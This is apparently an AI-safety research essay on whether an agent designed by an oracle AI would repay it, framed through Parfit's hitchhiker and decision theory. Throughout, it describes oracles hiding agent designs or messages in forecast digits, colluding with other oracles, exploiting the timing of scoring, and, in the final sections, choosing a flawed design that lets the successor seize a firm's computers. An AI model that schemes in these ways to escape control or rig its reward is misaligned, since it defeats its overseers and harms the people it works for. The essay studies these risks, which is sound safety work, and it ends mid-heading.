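# Would an AI agent repay the oracle that designed it? Parfit's hitchhiker and deals between oracles and their successors

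## Oracles, rewards and the hitchhiker in the desert

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. Suppose a research group asks an oracle how to build an agent, a system that can act in the world by, for example, running software, holding money or ordering equipment. The group scores the answer, and training has made the oracle give whatever answer will score highest. The oracle supplies a design, the group builds it, and the agent proves capable enough that it could eventually change the record of the oracle's score. Many designs would have satisfied the group, so the oracle might have picked one that suits the agent, expecting something in return. Would the agent repay the oracle, even though it already exists, has its power and needs nothing further from the oracle?

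An oracle's successor is the agent that people build from the oracle's answer. Repayment is anything the successor does, once it has power, to raise the reward of the oracle that designed it. The crude form is overwriting the oracle's score. The successor could also use simulated reward, which means running copies of the session in which the oracle answered and giving every copy a high reward. This would matter to an oracle that can't tell whether it is the original or a copy. In both cases the successor repays the oracle after it already has what it wanted, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver foresees that the traveller will pay afterward.

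### Oracles and their episodes

An oracle is attractive because it does so little. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an AI confined to a box with a single output channel, but notes that even a perfect box leaves a risk, because people act on the oracle's answers. A clever enough oracle could bribe or blackmail its users into releasing it, or give answers whose side effects lead to its release. The paper deliberately models the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would eventually free it, and freedom carries the maximum reward. Such an oracle gives the output that frees it, whatever the question was.

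*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) places the current "Scientist AI" programme, which aims to build systems that predict and never act, in the same line of research as Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs.

People would ask an oracle to design an agent mostly because the oracle cannot do any work itself, and work is a large part of what people want from AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking an oracle which research project on a list, with machine learning among the topics, is most likely to succeed. Asking it for the design of an agent is only a small step further.

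The usual safeguard is to limit the oracle's reward to one episode, the bounded period whose reward the oracle is meant to care about, usually one question and its scoring. Caring only about that reward means that the oracle gives whichever of two possible answers has the higher expected reward within the episode, and nothing outside the episode affects its choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard this limit as crucial for one of their designs, since an oracle whose reward covered many questions could give a series of individually harmless answers that together lead to its release. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode more generally, as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. By that definition, an episode can extend beyond a single conversation, because work from several transcripts can contribute to one reward. A system has hardly any time to seize control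 of anything if it collects its reward after one small task, but it may have plenty if it treats its whole deployment as one episode.

Neither definition specifies when the reward is given, which matters for the deal between oracle and successor. If the group scores the design on the day it arrives, the successor does not yet exist, and all it could do for the oracle later is run copies of it. If the group waits a year to see how well the agent performs, the successor exists for most of that year, while the oracle's reward is still undecided. This can happen even in an episode with only one question.

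### Two designs for a safe oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first proposal is the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only in the rare cases where people never see its answer. Say a company wants a forecast of its share price in three months. A random device decides whether people will read the forecast. Ninety-nine times in a hundred they do, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. In the remaining case, called an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automated system instead stores the forecast, waits three months, compares it with the real price and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

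The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's output, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is a common choice. Since nobody reads the output in an erasure, the output cannot affect F, and the oracle maximizes its expected reward by reporting the value it expects F to have if nobody reads its answer. Manipulating readers earns the oracle nothing, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads the output.

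Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was erased, the companies earned fixed profits ranging from 25 down to 0. When it was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and a company earned 70 per cent of its fixed profit plus 60 per cent of the profit the oracle had predicted. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 if the public forecast was 6. The network learned only from cases where the forecast was erased. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its error on the public forecasts did not, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody saw the forecast.

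Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions on this ground. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a Scientist AI how likely an event would be if the system's output were immediately deleted. But anyone who reads the reply knows that nobody deleted it, so where the outcome depends on what readers believe, the reply describes a different situation from the one they are in. This objection concerns the reply's usefulness and doesn't affect the safety argument.

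Asking an oracle to design an agent raises a different problem for the safety argument. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the answers people read are only as good as the scoring in the cases they don't read. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer is erased. Similarly, an oracle asked for an agent gets a meaningful score only if the automated system builds the agent and tries it out after an erasure. The successor then exists in exactly the cases where reward is at stake, and the safety guarantee holds only as long as nothing can manipulate the automated scorer. If nobody builds the agent after an erasure, a lone oracle's successor exists only in cases where the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero.

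Using more than one oracle creates further problems. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is erased, because the first would foresee this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The post *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* adds that two counterfactual oracles could each slip into its output a design for an agent that rewards the other.

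Their other proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answer can be. The oracle must choose from a short list of answers that its users have checked for anything that might lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme version, it can answer only yes or no. In a larger example, the list holds the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle must predict which share will do best over the coming week. Its reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's actual rank. With ten companies, the reward is 1 for naming the best performer, 7/9 for the third and 0 for the last.

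An oracle that can only choose from a list of a few dozen answers can't output a blueprint, but it can name one. Suppose engineers draw up eight designs for an agent, the oracle picks one, they build it, and the oracle's reward depends on how the agent performs. The successor then always exists before the reward is settled, since the oracle's answer is never erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for this kind of oracle are those where naming a possibility makes it likely, because the oracle is then determining the outcome more than describing it. "Which of these agents should we build?" seems to be such a question.

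Several low-bandwidth oracles can also get round the limit together. Suppose users trust any message of up to five bits but want an answer that needs ten. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second, which allows 1,024 combined messages that nobody has checked. This is not a problem if the users can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, each oracle can contribute half of a message that frees them both.

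### The traveller and the driver

Parfit (1984) introduces the hitchhiker in *Reasons and Persons* to test what he calls the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person's one supremely rational aim is that their own life go as well as possible. A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver nearby, a stranger, and promises her a great reward if she rescues him, but he can pay only when they reach his home. He is transparent, in that a blush or his tone of voice always gives away a lie. He is also "never self-denying", which Parfit uses to mean that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying the reward once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he will break his promise. The stranger can see that he knows this, and she drives on.

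(Parfit tells the story as "I" and "you"; the man and the woman are for convenience.)

Parfit argues that the man cannot save himself by deciding, in the desert, to keep his word, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the man can decide to pay, he must believe that he will stop being never self-denying, and on Parfit's assumptions he would believe this only if it were true.

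Parfit does not think the story refutes the Self-interest Theory. Under the theory, it is rational for the man to become trustworthy if he can, because he will then get the lift, but it is still irrational for him to pay when the time comes. The theory therefore implies that it can be rational to make oneself into someone who will act irrationally.

Later writers turned the story into a problem about decision rules. In Yudkowsky's version, given in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, the traveller and the driver are both perfectly selfish and perfectly calculating. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his career studying the tiny facial movements that reveal lies. Ekman doesn't want to pursue payment in small claims court, so he asks whether the traveller can honestly promise him $1,000 from a cash machine once they reach town. Yudkowsky grants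 that most people would pay out of honesty. The puzzle is whether an agent without that scruple, who follows the correct decision rule, would get out of the desert alive.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy, the fare is $1,000, and dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If the driver errs one time in a hundred whether or not the traveller is telling the truth, a traveller who would pay faces an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. A traveller who would not pay faces an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. On the same assumptions, the traveller who would pay has the lower expected loss as long as the driver's accuracy is above 50.025 per cent. Yudkowsky also says that the problem is serious even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

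These figures compare kinds of traveller, but they do not settle what a traveller who is already in town has reason to do, which is the whole difficulty. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a later page of the same name by Academian and Heighn, describes a problem in which an agent must make a sacrifice after receiving the benefit that the sacrifice was for. Any selfish traveller would pay if the fare were due before the lift, or if a court could enforce the promise or breaking it would harm the traveller's reputation. In the story, the lift is over, the driver cannot take it back or punish anyone, and the two will never meet again.

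The oracle is in the driver's position. It gives first, by choosing a design, and cannot make the successor repay it afterwards. The successor is like the traveller once he has reached town, because it already has its power when the time comes to repay. The driver can read the traveller's face and hear him promise to pay, but the successor does not yet exist when the oracle decides. The oracle can therefore rely only on a forecast of what an agent built to this design would do.

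### What each decision theory does

Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best effects. To evaluate an act, the agent changes its act in its model of the world, traces everything that change would cause, and holds the rest fixed. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe it as the academic standard. In town, a causal agent refuses to pay the $1,000 because the rescue is in the past and no act can now change it. In the desert, the same agent foresees this refusal, cannot honestly say it will pay, and dies.

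Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act it would be most glad to learn it had performed. It weighs outcomes by how probable they are given the act, whether or not the act causes them. Once in town, an evidential agent would also refuse to pay. Travellers who pay tend to be those who got a lift, but the agent has already seen that it got one, so the only news it would get from paying is that it is $1,000 poorer. A driver who predicts this refusal leaves the agent to die in the desert.

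Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory instead. An agent following it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything computes that procedure, including inside a predictor's forecast. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to show 7336, but they can't show different answers if both are working. The traveller's decision in town is linked in the same way to the traveller's earlier expectation of it in the desert, which is what shows in the face. A functional agent in town therefore compares a world where its procedure outputs "pay" and it was rescued with one where its procedure outputs "refuse" and it was left to die. It pays, so in the desert it can truthfully say yes, and it gets the lift. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is not yet a general method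 for working out which things depend on a procedure's output in this way, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have judged best before learning its present situation. Soares and Fallenstein use "policy" to mean a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, and the best policy here includes "on finding yourself in town, pay the driver". The updateless agent still follows that policy after it arrives in town, so it pays and survives. The two rules overlap a good deal, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in passing that their preferred formulation also chooses whole policies.

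Another puzzle, counterfactual mugging, shows more clearly what it means to ignore one's present situation. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid $1,000 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $1,000. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $499,500 on average, so an updateless agent pays, while a causal agent keeps its money. Unlike the hitchhiker, who has had the lift by the time he pays, the agent who pays here gets nothing in return, because the coin landed heads.

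A causal agent can also get out of the desert by precommitting, which means binding itself beforehand to a later act. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes this as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer decides anything. He is writing about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it has foreseen that the agent will leave a smaller prize behind. He calls it uncontroversial that an agent able to bind itself before the prediction should do so. The same reasoning applies to the hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that causal and evidential agents would do better if they could bind themselves to pay. A causal agent in the desert would do this if it could, because binding itself there causes the rescue. It would then pay in town because it would have no decision left to make.

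Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal agent free to rewrite itself will bind its future behaviour for predictions not yet made, but not for predictions already made from its original code, because rewriting itself now cannot affect those. A traveller can therefore bind itself while the driver is still predicting whether it will pay. The oracle, however, makes its forecast before the successor first runs, so any binding would have to be part of the successor's design.

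When two parties cannot communicate, bind themselves or enforce a deal, the only option left is acausal trade, in which each acts on a prediction of the other. In the purest cases, they never come into contact. The deal between an oracle and its successor only half fits. *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* observes that the later AI will most likely be able to see what the oracles did. The successor can therefore look up the answer that led people to build it, and only the oracle has to act on a prediction.

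## Versions of the deal described since 2010

Paul Christiano (2010) described an early version of the deal, which involves no design, in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He asked how people could safely get work out of an AI that wants to destroy them. He pictured the AI as a genie in a bottle that can speak only to an automatic filter. The genie's owner can either destroy it or release it into another world, where it cannot harm this one. The genie wants release more than anything else, even the end of humanity.

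Christiano's plan was to get proofs of theorems from genies without letting any genie choose which proof people would read. The filter checks each genie's answer and tells the owner only whether it is a valid proof. The owner puts each question to a new genie, asking first for a proof of length 1, then for one of length 2, and so on until a genie succeeds. The owner then works out the proof bit by bit by asking further genies for one that begins with particular bits, such as 0 or 10. The owner frees every genie that supplies a proof and destroys every genie that doesn't. If they all do their best, the owner ends up with the shortest proof they could find. This takes about two questions per bit, though Christiano also sketched a faster search that would need only about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion.

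For a real AI, Christiano replaced release and destruction with two buttons. The AI wants people to press its reward button before they press its punishment button, and they destroy it once it has answered. His main concern was that an AI that could have found a proof might pretend to fail and accept the punishment, if its failure helped a future AI to escape and it trusted that AI to press its reward button many times. The later AI would press the button in the same world in which people saw the false result, but by then it would already be free and the earlier AI would no longer exist. The earlier AI therefore has to trust it much as the driver has to trust the hitchhiker.

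Christiano saw two ways to avoid this problem. The AI could care most about which button is pressed first, so that no number of later presses would make up for an early punishment. Or people could destroy all information about what the AI wanted, so that no later AI could work out how to reward it. He thought the second option might require running the AI on a quantum computer, and called it completely impractical unless advanced AI was a very long way off.

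### How the genies might cooperate

A commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* explained how a false "no" could help something escape. Suppose the shortest proof has 900 symbols, and the shortest proof with a harmful message hidden in it has 1,000. If the genie asked about 900 symbols withholds its proof, and so does every other genie that could have answered before 1,000, the owner ends up reading the harmful proof. The genies can do this without talking to each other if they follow a rule that each can work out alone, such as "hold out for the first proof that contains a harmful message". The genies that withhold proofs are destroyed, and the benefit goes to whatever the message sets free.

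Yudkowsky generalized this in a comment on the post, arguing that all the bottled genies could use timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, to predict that they were in similar situations and settle on the same plan without contact. Their goals could differ, as long as each did better with the plan than without it.

The argument that followed was mostly about that proviso. The user jimrandomh replied that a genie which puts avoiding punishment above everything else cannot do better by refusing, because the others have nothing to offer that would make up for the punishment. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, every genie here prefers that they all answer honestly. Christiano agreed, and added that a genie suffering the worst fate it can imagine has no reason to care what favours later genies might do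 for it. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, was unpersuaded. He argued that if the genies put any value on controlling the world, they would act as though making one joint decision, and asking them one at a time would achieve nothing.

nshepperd then suggested what the genies might be buying, and this comes closest to an oracle designing its own successor. Imagine that one genie wants paperclips, another staples, another buckets and another spoons. Each could give a proof only if it carried hidden information that would lead people to produce a free genie, built to pursue a compromise between all their goals. The paperclip genie would get fewer paperclips than from a successor of its own, but more than none. The genies are joint designers, the free genie pays all of them in the world where people read the proof, and they cooperate if their shares are worth more to them than the punishment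 costs. Christiano accepted that this would defeat his scheme. His defence was that it requires genies that value world domination later above human generosity now, and he gave examples of goals that would not have this feature, such as making the first paperclip as soon as possible.

The disagreement was now about what the AI wants, and keeping the genies apart did not settle it. Christiano's reply works if people can build an AI that cares about nothing after the first button press. He believed this was far easier than building one that shares human values, but he had no method for doing it, and he later withdrew the scheme. In one edit to the post, he conceded that nobody could prove that an AI that wants its reward button pressed would act to get it pressed. The AI might hold back because it feared that it was only a simulation, and that somebody would press the real button only if the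 simulated AI held back. In a second edit, he said that the scheme does not work at all and referred readers to comments by Wei Dai and cousin_it. Wei Dai had asked whether the genies might commit to cooperating before any of them had looked for a proof, when none could yet know whether it would be destroyed.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes a worry similar to the one from 2010. It is about AIs that aim at whatever training selects for, such as reward. Many of these would take little to satisfy, so other misaligned AIs (those whose aims conflict with their developers' aims) could easily win them over. Even incentives from outside the developer's systems might be enough. An AI could also make a similar offer to the AI monitoring it, if it can convincingly promise to reward the monitor after taking power.

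### Messages from an AI that does not exist yet

In *Contest* (2019), Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle of either design he had developed with O'Rourke. The user cousin_it submitted one for a counterfactual oracle. People commit to waiting a week if the oracle's answer is hidden, and then writing the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle's task is to predict that message, which might contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

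cousin_it also saw how to get messages from further ahead, and why nobody should. The people writing next week's message could themselves have an oracle's prediction of the message from the week after, and so on, like a line of people passing buckets. But suppose that at the far end of the line, in a world where the oracle's answers stay hidden, a misaligned AI takes power. It can then write the message itself. The oracle predicts what the AI would write, people in the present read it, and the AI can use it to make its own arrival more likely. The same could happen with other questions. One entry in the contest asked the oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum over some future period, and a commenter asked what would happen if another AI would have written some of those posts in order to manipulate people.

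In this version the oracle is honest and there is no repayment. Its forecast is dangerous because it is accurate. A commenter on a later post illustrated the size of the risk. Suppose an oracle looks a month ahead, there is a 1 per cent chance that a misaligned AI arises in that month, and people read a message drawn at random from the oracle's forecast. They then have a 1 per cent chance of reading whatever the AI chose to write. If they instead ask whether a research project has more than a 20 per cent chance of success, the AI's possible interference can shift the true figure by only about a percentage point, so a "yes" still means the chance is at least 19 per cent.

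cousin_it first concluded that oracles with long answers should not be used at all. Wei Dai thought this too categorical, since in some circumstances such an oracle might still be the best option available. The discussion then turned up a partial fix. What matters is what people do in the world where the oracle's answer is hidden. If they stop using oracles for N days whenever an erasure hides the answer of an oracle that looks N days ahead, nobody in that world is there to pass the next bucket. This stops the relay, but an AI that arises within those N days can still write a message that reaches back one step.

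### The chain of oracles

Armstrong turned the warning into a deal by adding a reward for the oracle. Suppose a company asks a counterfactual oracle on Tuesday what its share price will be on Thursday, and a misaligned AI is due to take power on Wednesday unless something makes that happen sooner. If an erasure hides the forecast, the oracle's reward depends on Thursday's price. By then the AI controls the price, along with everything else, and can make it match the oracle's forecast. The AI might also break open the oracle's box and give the oracle the maximum reward directly.

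The AI will make the forecast come true only if the forecast contains a message that would lead people to run a misaligned AI earlier, say on Tuesday. The oracle could put the message in the last few digits, where it would reduce accuracy almost not at all. Including the message doesn't lower the oracle's score when people read the forecast, and it gets the oracle a perfect score when they don't.

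The AI therefore repays the oracle in the rare world where nobody read the forecast, while the benefit comes in the common world where people did. Wei Dai pointed out that this requires an AI that would pay in counterfactual mugging, whereas the oracle can use ordinary causal reasoning. The AI can inspect the oracle's stored forecast on Wednesday, and its contents cause the AI to repay or not.

The deal can also include an oracle that people consulted on Monday about Wednesday's price. If an erasure hides Monday's forecast, people will probably still read Tuesday's, and the message in it gets them to run an AI on Tuesday. That AI is in power a day before Monday's oracle gets its score, so it can make Monday's forecast come true in return for a message that would get people to run an AI on Monday. An oracle consulted on Sunday about Tuesday can make the same deal with Monday's AI. The chain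 continues back as far as there are oracles with overlapping periods. If people do read the earliest forecast, they run a misaligned AI long before one would otherwise have existed.

The two-day period is only for convenience, but the deal does require several other conditions. Each oracle's forecast period must overlap with the next one's. Each AI must gain enough power to control the forecast quantity before the period ends. In the example, it has about a day to take over a stock market. The message must also bring an AI into being within the period, or at least make this more likely, because the oracle cares about nothing that happens later. Finally, the chain must end with a misaligned AI that would have arisen even if every oracle had been honest, and that is willing to give something up for a benefit in a world it will never see. Most of Armstrong's remedies make one of these conditions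 fail, for instance by keeping the forecasts very short.

Because of the last condition, Armstrong first said the chain could speed up a misaligned AI but could not create one. He then corrected this, because two oracles can create one together.

### Two oracles that reward each other

This is the exchange mentioned earlier, in which each of two counterfactual oracles, A and B, includes in its answer the design of an agent that will reward the other. If each oracle has its own random device for erasures, with a 1 per cent chance of erasure, there are four cases.

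| Answers hidden | Probability | What people read | Who can earn a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.01% | Nothing | A and B |
| A's only | 0.99% | B's answer | A |
| B's only | 0.99% | A's answer | B |
| Neither | 98.01% | Both answers | Nobody |

When an erasure hides A's answer, people read B's 99 times out of 100. If they build the agent that B designed, it can take control of whatever A was forecasting. Without needing to open A's box, the agent makes the outcome one for which A scores best if its hidden answer also contained a design. B gets nothing, because people read its answer. When B's answer is hidden and people read A's, the agent that A designed repays B, and A gets nothing.

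This deal has one advantage for the oracles over a deal between an oracle and its own successor. Neither agent repays its own designer, and neither has to be persuaded to repay after the fact, because its designer can build that behavior in. Each oracle has to predict whether the other will include a design.

Armstrong set this out as a game. Let ε be the chance of an erasure, G the amount A gains from the exchange when only A's answer is hidden, and L the amount A loses by having put a design in its answer when both are hidden. The loss arises because no agent is ever built in that case, and an honest forecast would have scored higher. The exchange raises A's expected reward if

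ε(1 − ε)G > ε²L,

which is the same as L < G(1 − ε)/ε. At 1 per cent, this becomes 0.0099G > 0.0001L, so the exchange pays unless the loss is about 99 times the gain or more.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that an honest forecast scores 0.80 on average, a forecast with a design in its last digits scores 0.79, and a forecast that an agent has rigged scores 1. The loss is 0.01 and the gain 0.20. In the cases where an erasure hides A's answer, honest forecasts average 0.80 and the exchange averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.79, or 0.9979. If scores run from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 1, so any gain above about 0.0101 is enough for the exchange to beat honesty.

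The exchange is so attractive because erasures are rare. At a 10 per cent chance of erasure the factor falls from 99 to 9, and at 50 per cent it falls to 1. But an oracle's users have good reason to keep erasures rare, because they get nothing from an answer they never read.

The factor of 99 also depends on people building the agent whenever they read the design. Suppose they do so only one time in 20, and A's design lowers its score by the same 0.01 whenever nobody builds B's agent. In the made-up case, the exchange then gives A a score of about 0.8004, against 0.80 for honesty. That small advantage would disappear if the design reduced A's accuracy slightly more. So how well the oracles can disguise a design, and how readily people act on one, probably matter more than the arithmetic of erasures.

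Armstrong says that two oracles using causal decision theory will not trade with each other. If B is honest, A does best by being honest too, because no agent will ever reward it for including a design. But under Armstrong's payoffs, if B includes a design, A does best by including one as well. Mutual honesty and the exchange of designs are therefore both stable. Two causal oracles will stay honest if each expects the other to be honest, but it is less clear what they would do if each had reason to expect a design from the other.

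B can supply such a reason. Suppose that A follows causal decision theory, B follows functional decision theory, and each knows the other's code. Before A decides, B commits to including a design. A reads B's code, sees that B will include a design, and works out by purely causal reasoning that it will earn more by including one too. B may not have to commit in advance if A can tell from B's code what B will do. Armstrong notes that this resembles extortion, but he thinks it is closer to trade because both oracles end up better off than if both had been honest. It is therefore not enough for A's owners to make their own oracle causal if somebody else is running a different kind.

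A doesn't have to know that B exists, either. If an oracle only suspects that there are others, it could design an agent that searches for them and rewards those that would have done the same. A commenter suggested that people could also provide the simulated reward. An oracle might give an argument that convinces its readers to reward every oracle that gives it. They would run the oracle's program again to find out what it had predicted, and then tell it that its prediction had come true.

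Another commenter described a case with two oracles and no deal. One oracle forecasts share prices and the other forecasts crop yields, each by simulating the world as it would be without its own answer. Both might produce numbers that encode the same misaligned AI. In the crop oracle's simulation, people read the share prices and end up running the AI, which then manages the harvest so that the yields encode it too. This makes the crop forecast correct, and the share forecast is correct for the corresponding reason. Neither forecast depends on a reward, so oracles could produce the same result without bargaining.

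### Low-bandwidth oracles that answer in turn

The low-bandwidth oracles of Armstrong and O'Rourke, by contrast, earn their reward in the world where people read their answers, but even one of them can do a favour for a future AI. *Contest* gives the example of asking an oracle which research team to fund. The users also fund a second team, chosen at random, and reward the oracle if they judge a year later that its choice did better. cousin_it pointed out that if a misaligned AI is about to arise and one of the choices in a question like this would stop it, the oracle will recommend another, under which the AI wins and then gives the oracle the maximum reward. The oracle helps the AI here without designing it.

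The contest's rules prevent a single oracle from spelling out a design over a series of short answers, since nobody may ask it another question until its episode is over. Several oracles can still split a design between them, like the two that each gave half of a message. Suppose that one oracle gives an answer, a second oracle sees it and gives its own, and the two answers together lead people to create an agent that rewards both. The second oracle will complete the pair because that brings it the highest reward. The first oracle foresees this and begins the pair. The same reasoning works for any number of oracles. If each answer carries five bits, a design 10,000 bits long needs 2,000 oracles.

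This deal requires only causal decision theory. The first oracle's answer causes the second's, the two answers cause people to create the agent, and the agent then causes the reward, all in one world. Counterfactual oracles can't make this deal, because the agent would exist only in worlds where people had read their answers, and in those worlds the oracles have no reward to gain. They can trade only by exchanging something in a world they don't care about for something in a world they do. Armstrong therefore concluded that a more sophisticated decision theory would not help with low-bandwidth oracles that answer in turn.

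He thought oracles would be safer if they answered at the same moment and in isolation. An oracle that follows causal decision theory would then have no earlier answer to build on and no way to influence the others. Oracles that follow functional decision theory would still be dangerous, because each could treat its choice as determining what similar oracles choose.

Timing limits the sequence more than the size of the answers does. The agent must be in power and able to reward the first oracle before that oracle's episode ends, which is hard if 2,000 other oracles have to answer in between. Armstrong also assumes that the finished agent rewards every oracle that contributed. But the last oracle gains nothing from the first one's reward, and could just as well complete a design that rewards only itself. The early oracles would therefore need to start a design that still rewards them however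 the later ones finish it.

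## What each side gives and when the deal pays

An oracle that writes the whole design doesn't have to account for how other oracles will finish it. Suppose a firm asks a single oracle to design an agent to manage its purchasing, and plans to score the design by how much money the agent saves in six months. Many designs would do the job. A plain design only buys supplies. A loaded design buys them about as well, but has a flaw that could let the agent take over the firm's computers, including the one that stores the oracle's score. The firm would have trouble telling the two apart.

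The ride in Parfit's story corresponds to the firm building the agent with its flaw left in. Reaching town corresponds to the agent controlling the firm's computers, and the fare is whatever the agent then does for the oracle's score.

The oracle gives up very little for its side of the deal. Parfit's stranger would have to drive a man home in the middle of the night, while the oracle only has to hand over one design instead of another. It loses whatever score it expects to miss by switching, which is zero if the two designs would save the firm the same amount.

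### A driver who writes the hitchhiker

Parfit's stranger meets one man, whose character is already fixed, and she can only read his face. The oracle can search many possible agents for one that it expects to repay it. So the deal requires only that some possible agent would repay its designer, that the oracle can find that agent's design, and that the firm would accept it. A low-bandwidth oracle has fewer options, like a driver who comes across eight stranded travellers and has room for one.

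If the oracle chooses the plain design, the agent with the flaw will never run. Since that agent doesn't exist yet, there is no one to leave behind, as there is when the driver leaves the hitchhiker in the desert. A successor that does exist would have to work out whether it should count never running as a fate it escaped.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver can give the traveller a ride directly, but the oracle depends on the firm's engineers to build the agent. They might reject the oracle's design, or repair the flaw without knowing what it was for. They might also build the agent but confine it too well for it to take over anything. The oracle can therefore offer its successor only a chance of being built and taking over the firm. The deal also harms the people at the firm, since the successor takes over the firm in order to repay the oracle. The rescue in the desert leaves both parties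 better off and harms nobody, which is probably one reason why readers want the traveller to be someone who pays.

### Why the oracle needs only causal reasoning

Decision theories disagree about what the traveller should do. The driver's decision is easier, because she only has to compare what will happen if she stops with what will happen if she drives on. A driver who follows causal decision theory and wants the money will stop for anyone who is likely enough to pay.

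The oracle decides in the same way. Its answer determines which agent the firm builds. That agent may or may not take over the computers, and may or may not raise the oracle's score. These are all ordinary effects of the answer, so an oracle that follows causal decision theory traces them for each design and gives the one with the highest expected score.

Unlike two counterfactual oracles that exchange designs, a single oracle doesn't have to guess what another oracle will do.

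Limiting the oracle's concern to one episode doesn't prevent any of this, because the limit restricts which reward the oracle cares about but not how it can get that reward. If the oracle answers in January and the firm scores the design in July, everything the agent does in between can affect the oracle's reward. The oracle does need to estimate whether the agent would repay, and how it could make that estimate is a separate problem.

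### The break-even condition

Let h be the oracle's expected reward for an honest answer, l its reward if the deal fails, and R its reward if the successor repays. Let b be the chance that people build the agent and it gains power in time, and r the chance that it repays once it has power. Repayment then happens with probability br, and the loaded design has an expected reward of

brR + (1 − br)l.

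The deal pays when this is greater than h. Subtracting l from both sides gives br(R − l) > h − l, so the condition is

br > (h − l)/(R − l).

The numerator is what the oracle gives up if the deal fails. The denominator is how much the oracle gains from being repaid once it has given the loaded design.

An invented example shows how much depends on l. Let R be 1, h be 0.8 and b be 0.6. Suppose first that the loaded design is noticeably worse at purchasing, so that l, what the oracle gets if the deal fails, is only 0.6. Then br must exceed 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, so r must exceed 0.83, which means the oracle would have to be fairly sure that its successor would repay.

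Now suppose that the oracle can hide the design in unimportant digits of its answer while giving up almost nothing, so that l is 0.79. Then br must exceed 0.01/0.21, or about 0.048, and r only has to exceed about 0.08. The oracle would accept this deal even if it thought the successor was nine times as likely to keep everything for itself as to repay. To rule the deal out, an argument would therefore have to show that agents almost certainly wouldn't repay, or that the oracle couldn't hide the design while giving up so little.

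The successor's chance of gaining power, b, matters as much as its chance of repaying, because the two are multiplied together. With the costly design, the deal can't pay if b is below one half, however trustworthy the successor is. With the well-hidden design, it can still pay when b is as low as about 5 per cent. If the firm scored the design after a week instead of six months, b might fall to 2 per cent, and even certain repayment would not be worth a hundredth of a point.

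An oracle that already does well has less to gain from a deal. If an honest answer would score 0.99 and the loaded design 0.98, the oracle still risks only 0.01, but br must exceed one half because repayment can add at most 0.02. A higher maximum reward lowers the r needed. If a successor could write in a score of 10, and the oracle valued that at ten times the usual maximum, even the design that sacrifices more of the oracle's score would be worthwhile with r above only about 0.035.

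The condition treats all failures alike, which is too simple. A successor that never gains power leaves the oracle with whatever the firm thinks of the design. A successor that gains power and doesn't repay could leave it with something quite different. It might go on buying supplies well to avoid attention, and the oracle would get the 0.8 it could have had honestly. Or it might wreck the firm in the spring, and then nobody would score the oracle at all. If m is the oracle's reward when the successor has power and doesn't repay, the deal pays when

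brR + b(1 − r)m + (1 − b)l > h.

On the same invented figures, and taking a missing score as zero, the oracle needs these chances of repayment:

| Reward if the successor never gains power | r needed if m = 0.8 | r needed if m = l | r needed if m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (costly design) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 0.79 (well-hidden design) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

Hiding the design well keeps the oracle's possible loss small only if a selfish successor would leave the oracle's score alone. If the successor would destroy the scoring, the oracle risks its whole reward, not just the hundredth of a point it lost by giving the design. The deal is then worthwhile only if the successor is at least about 81 per cent likely to repay.

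### How a successor could pay

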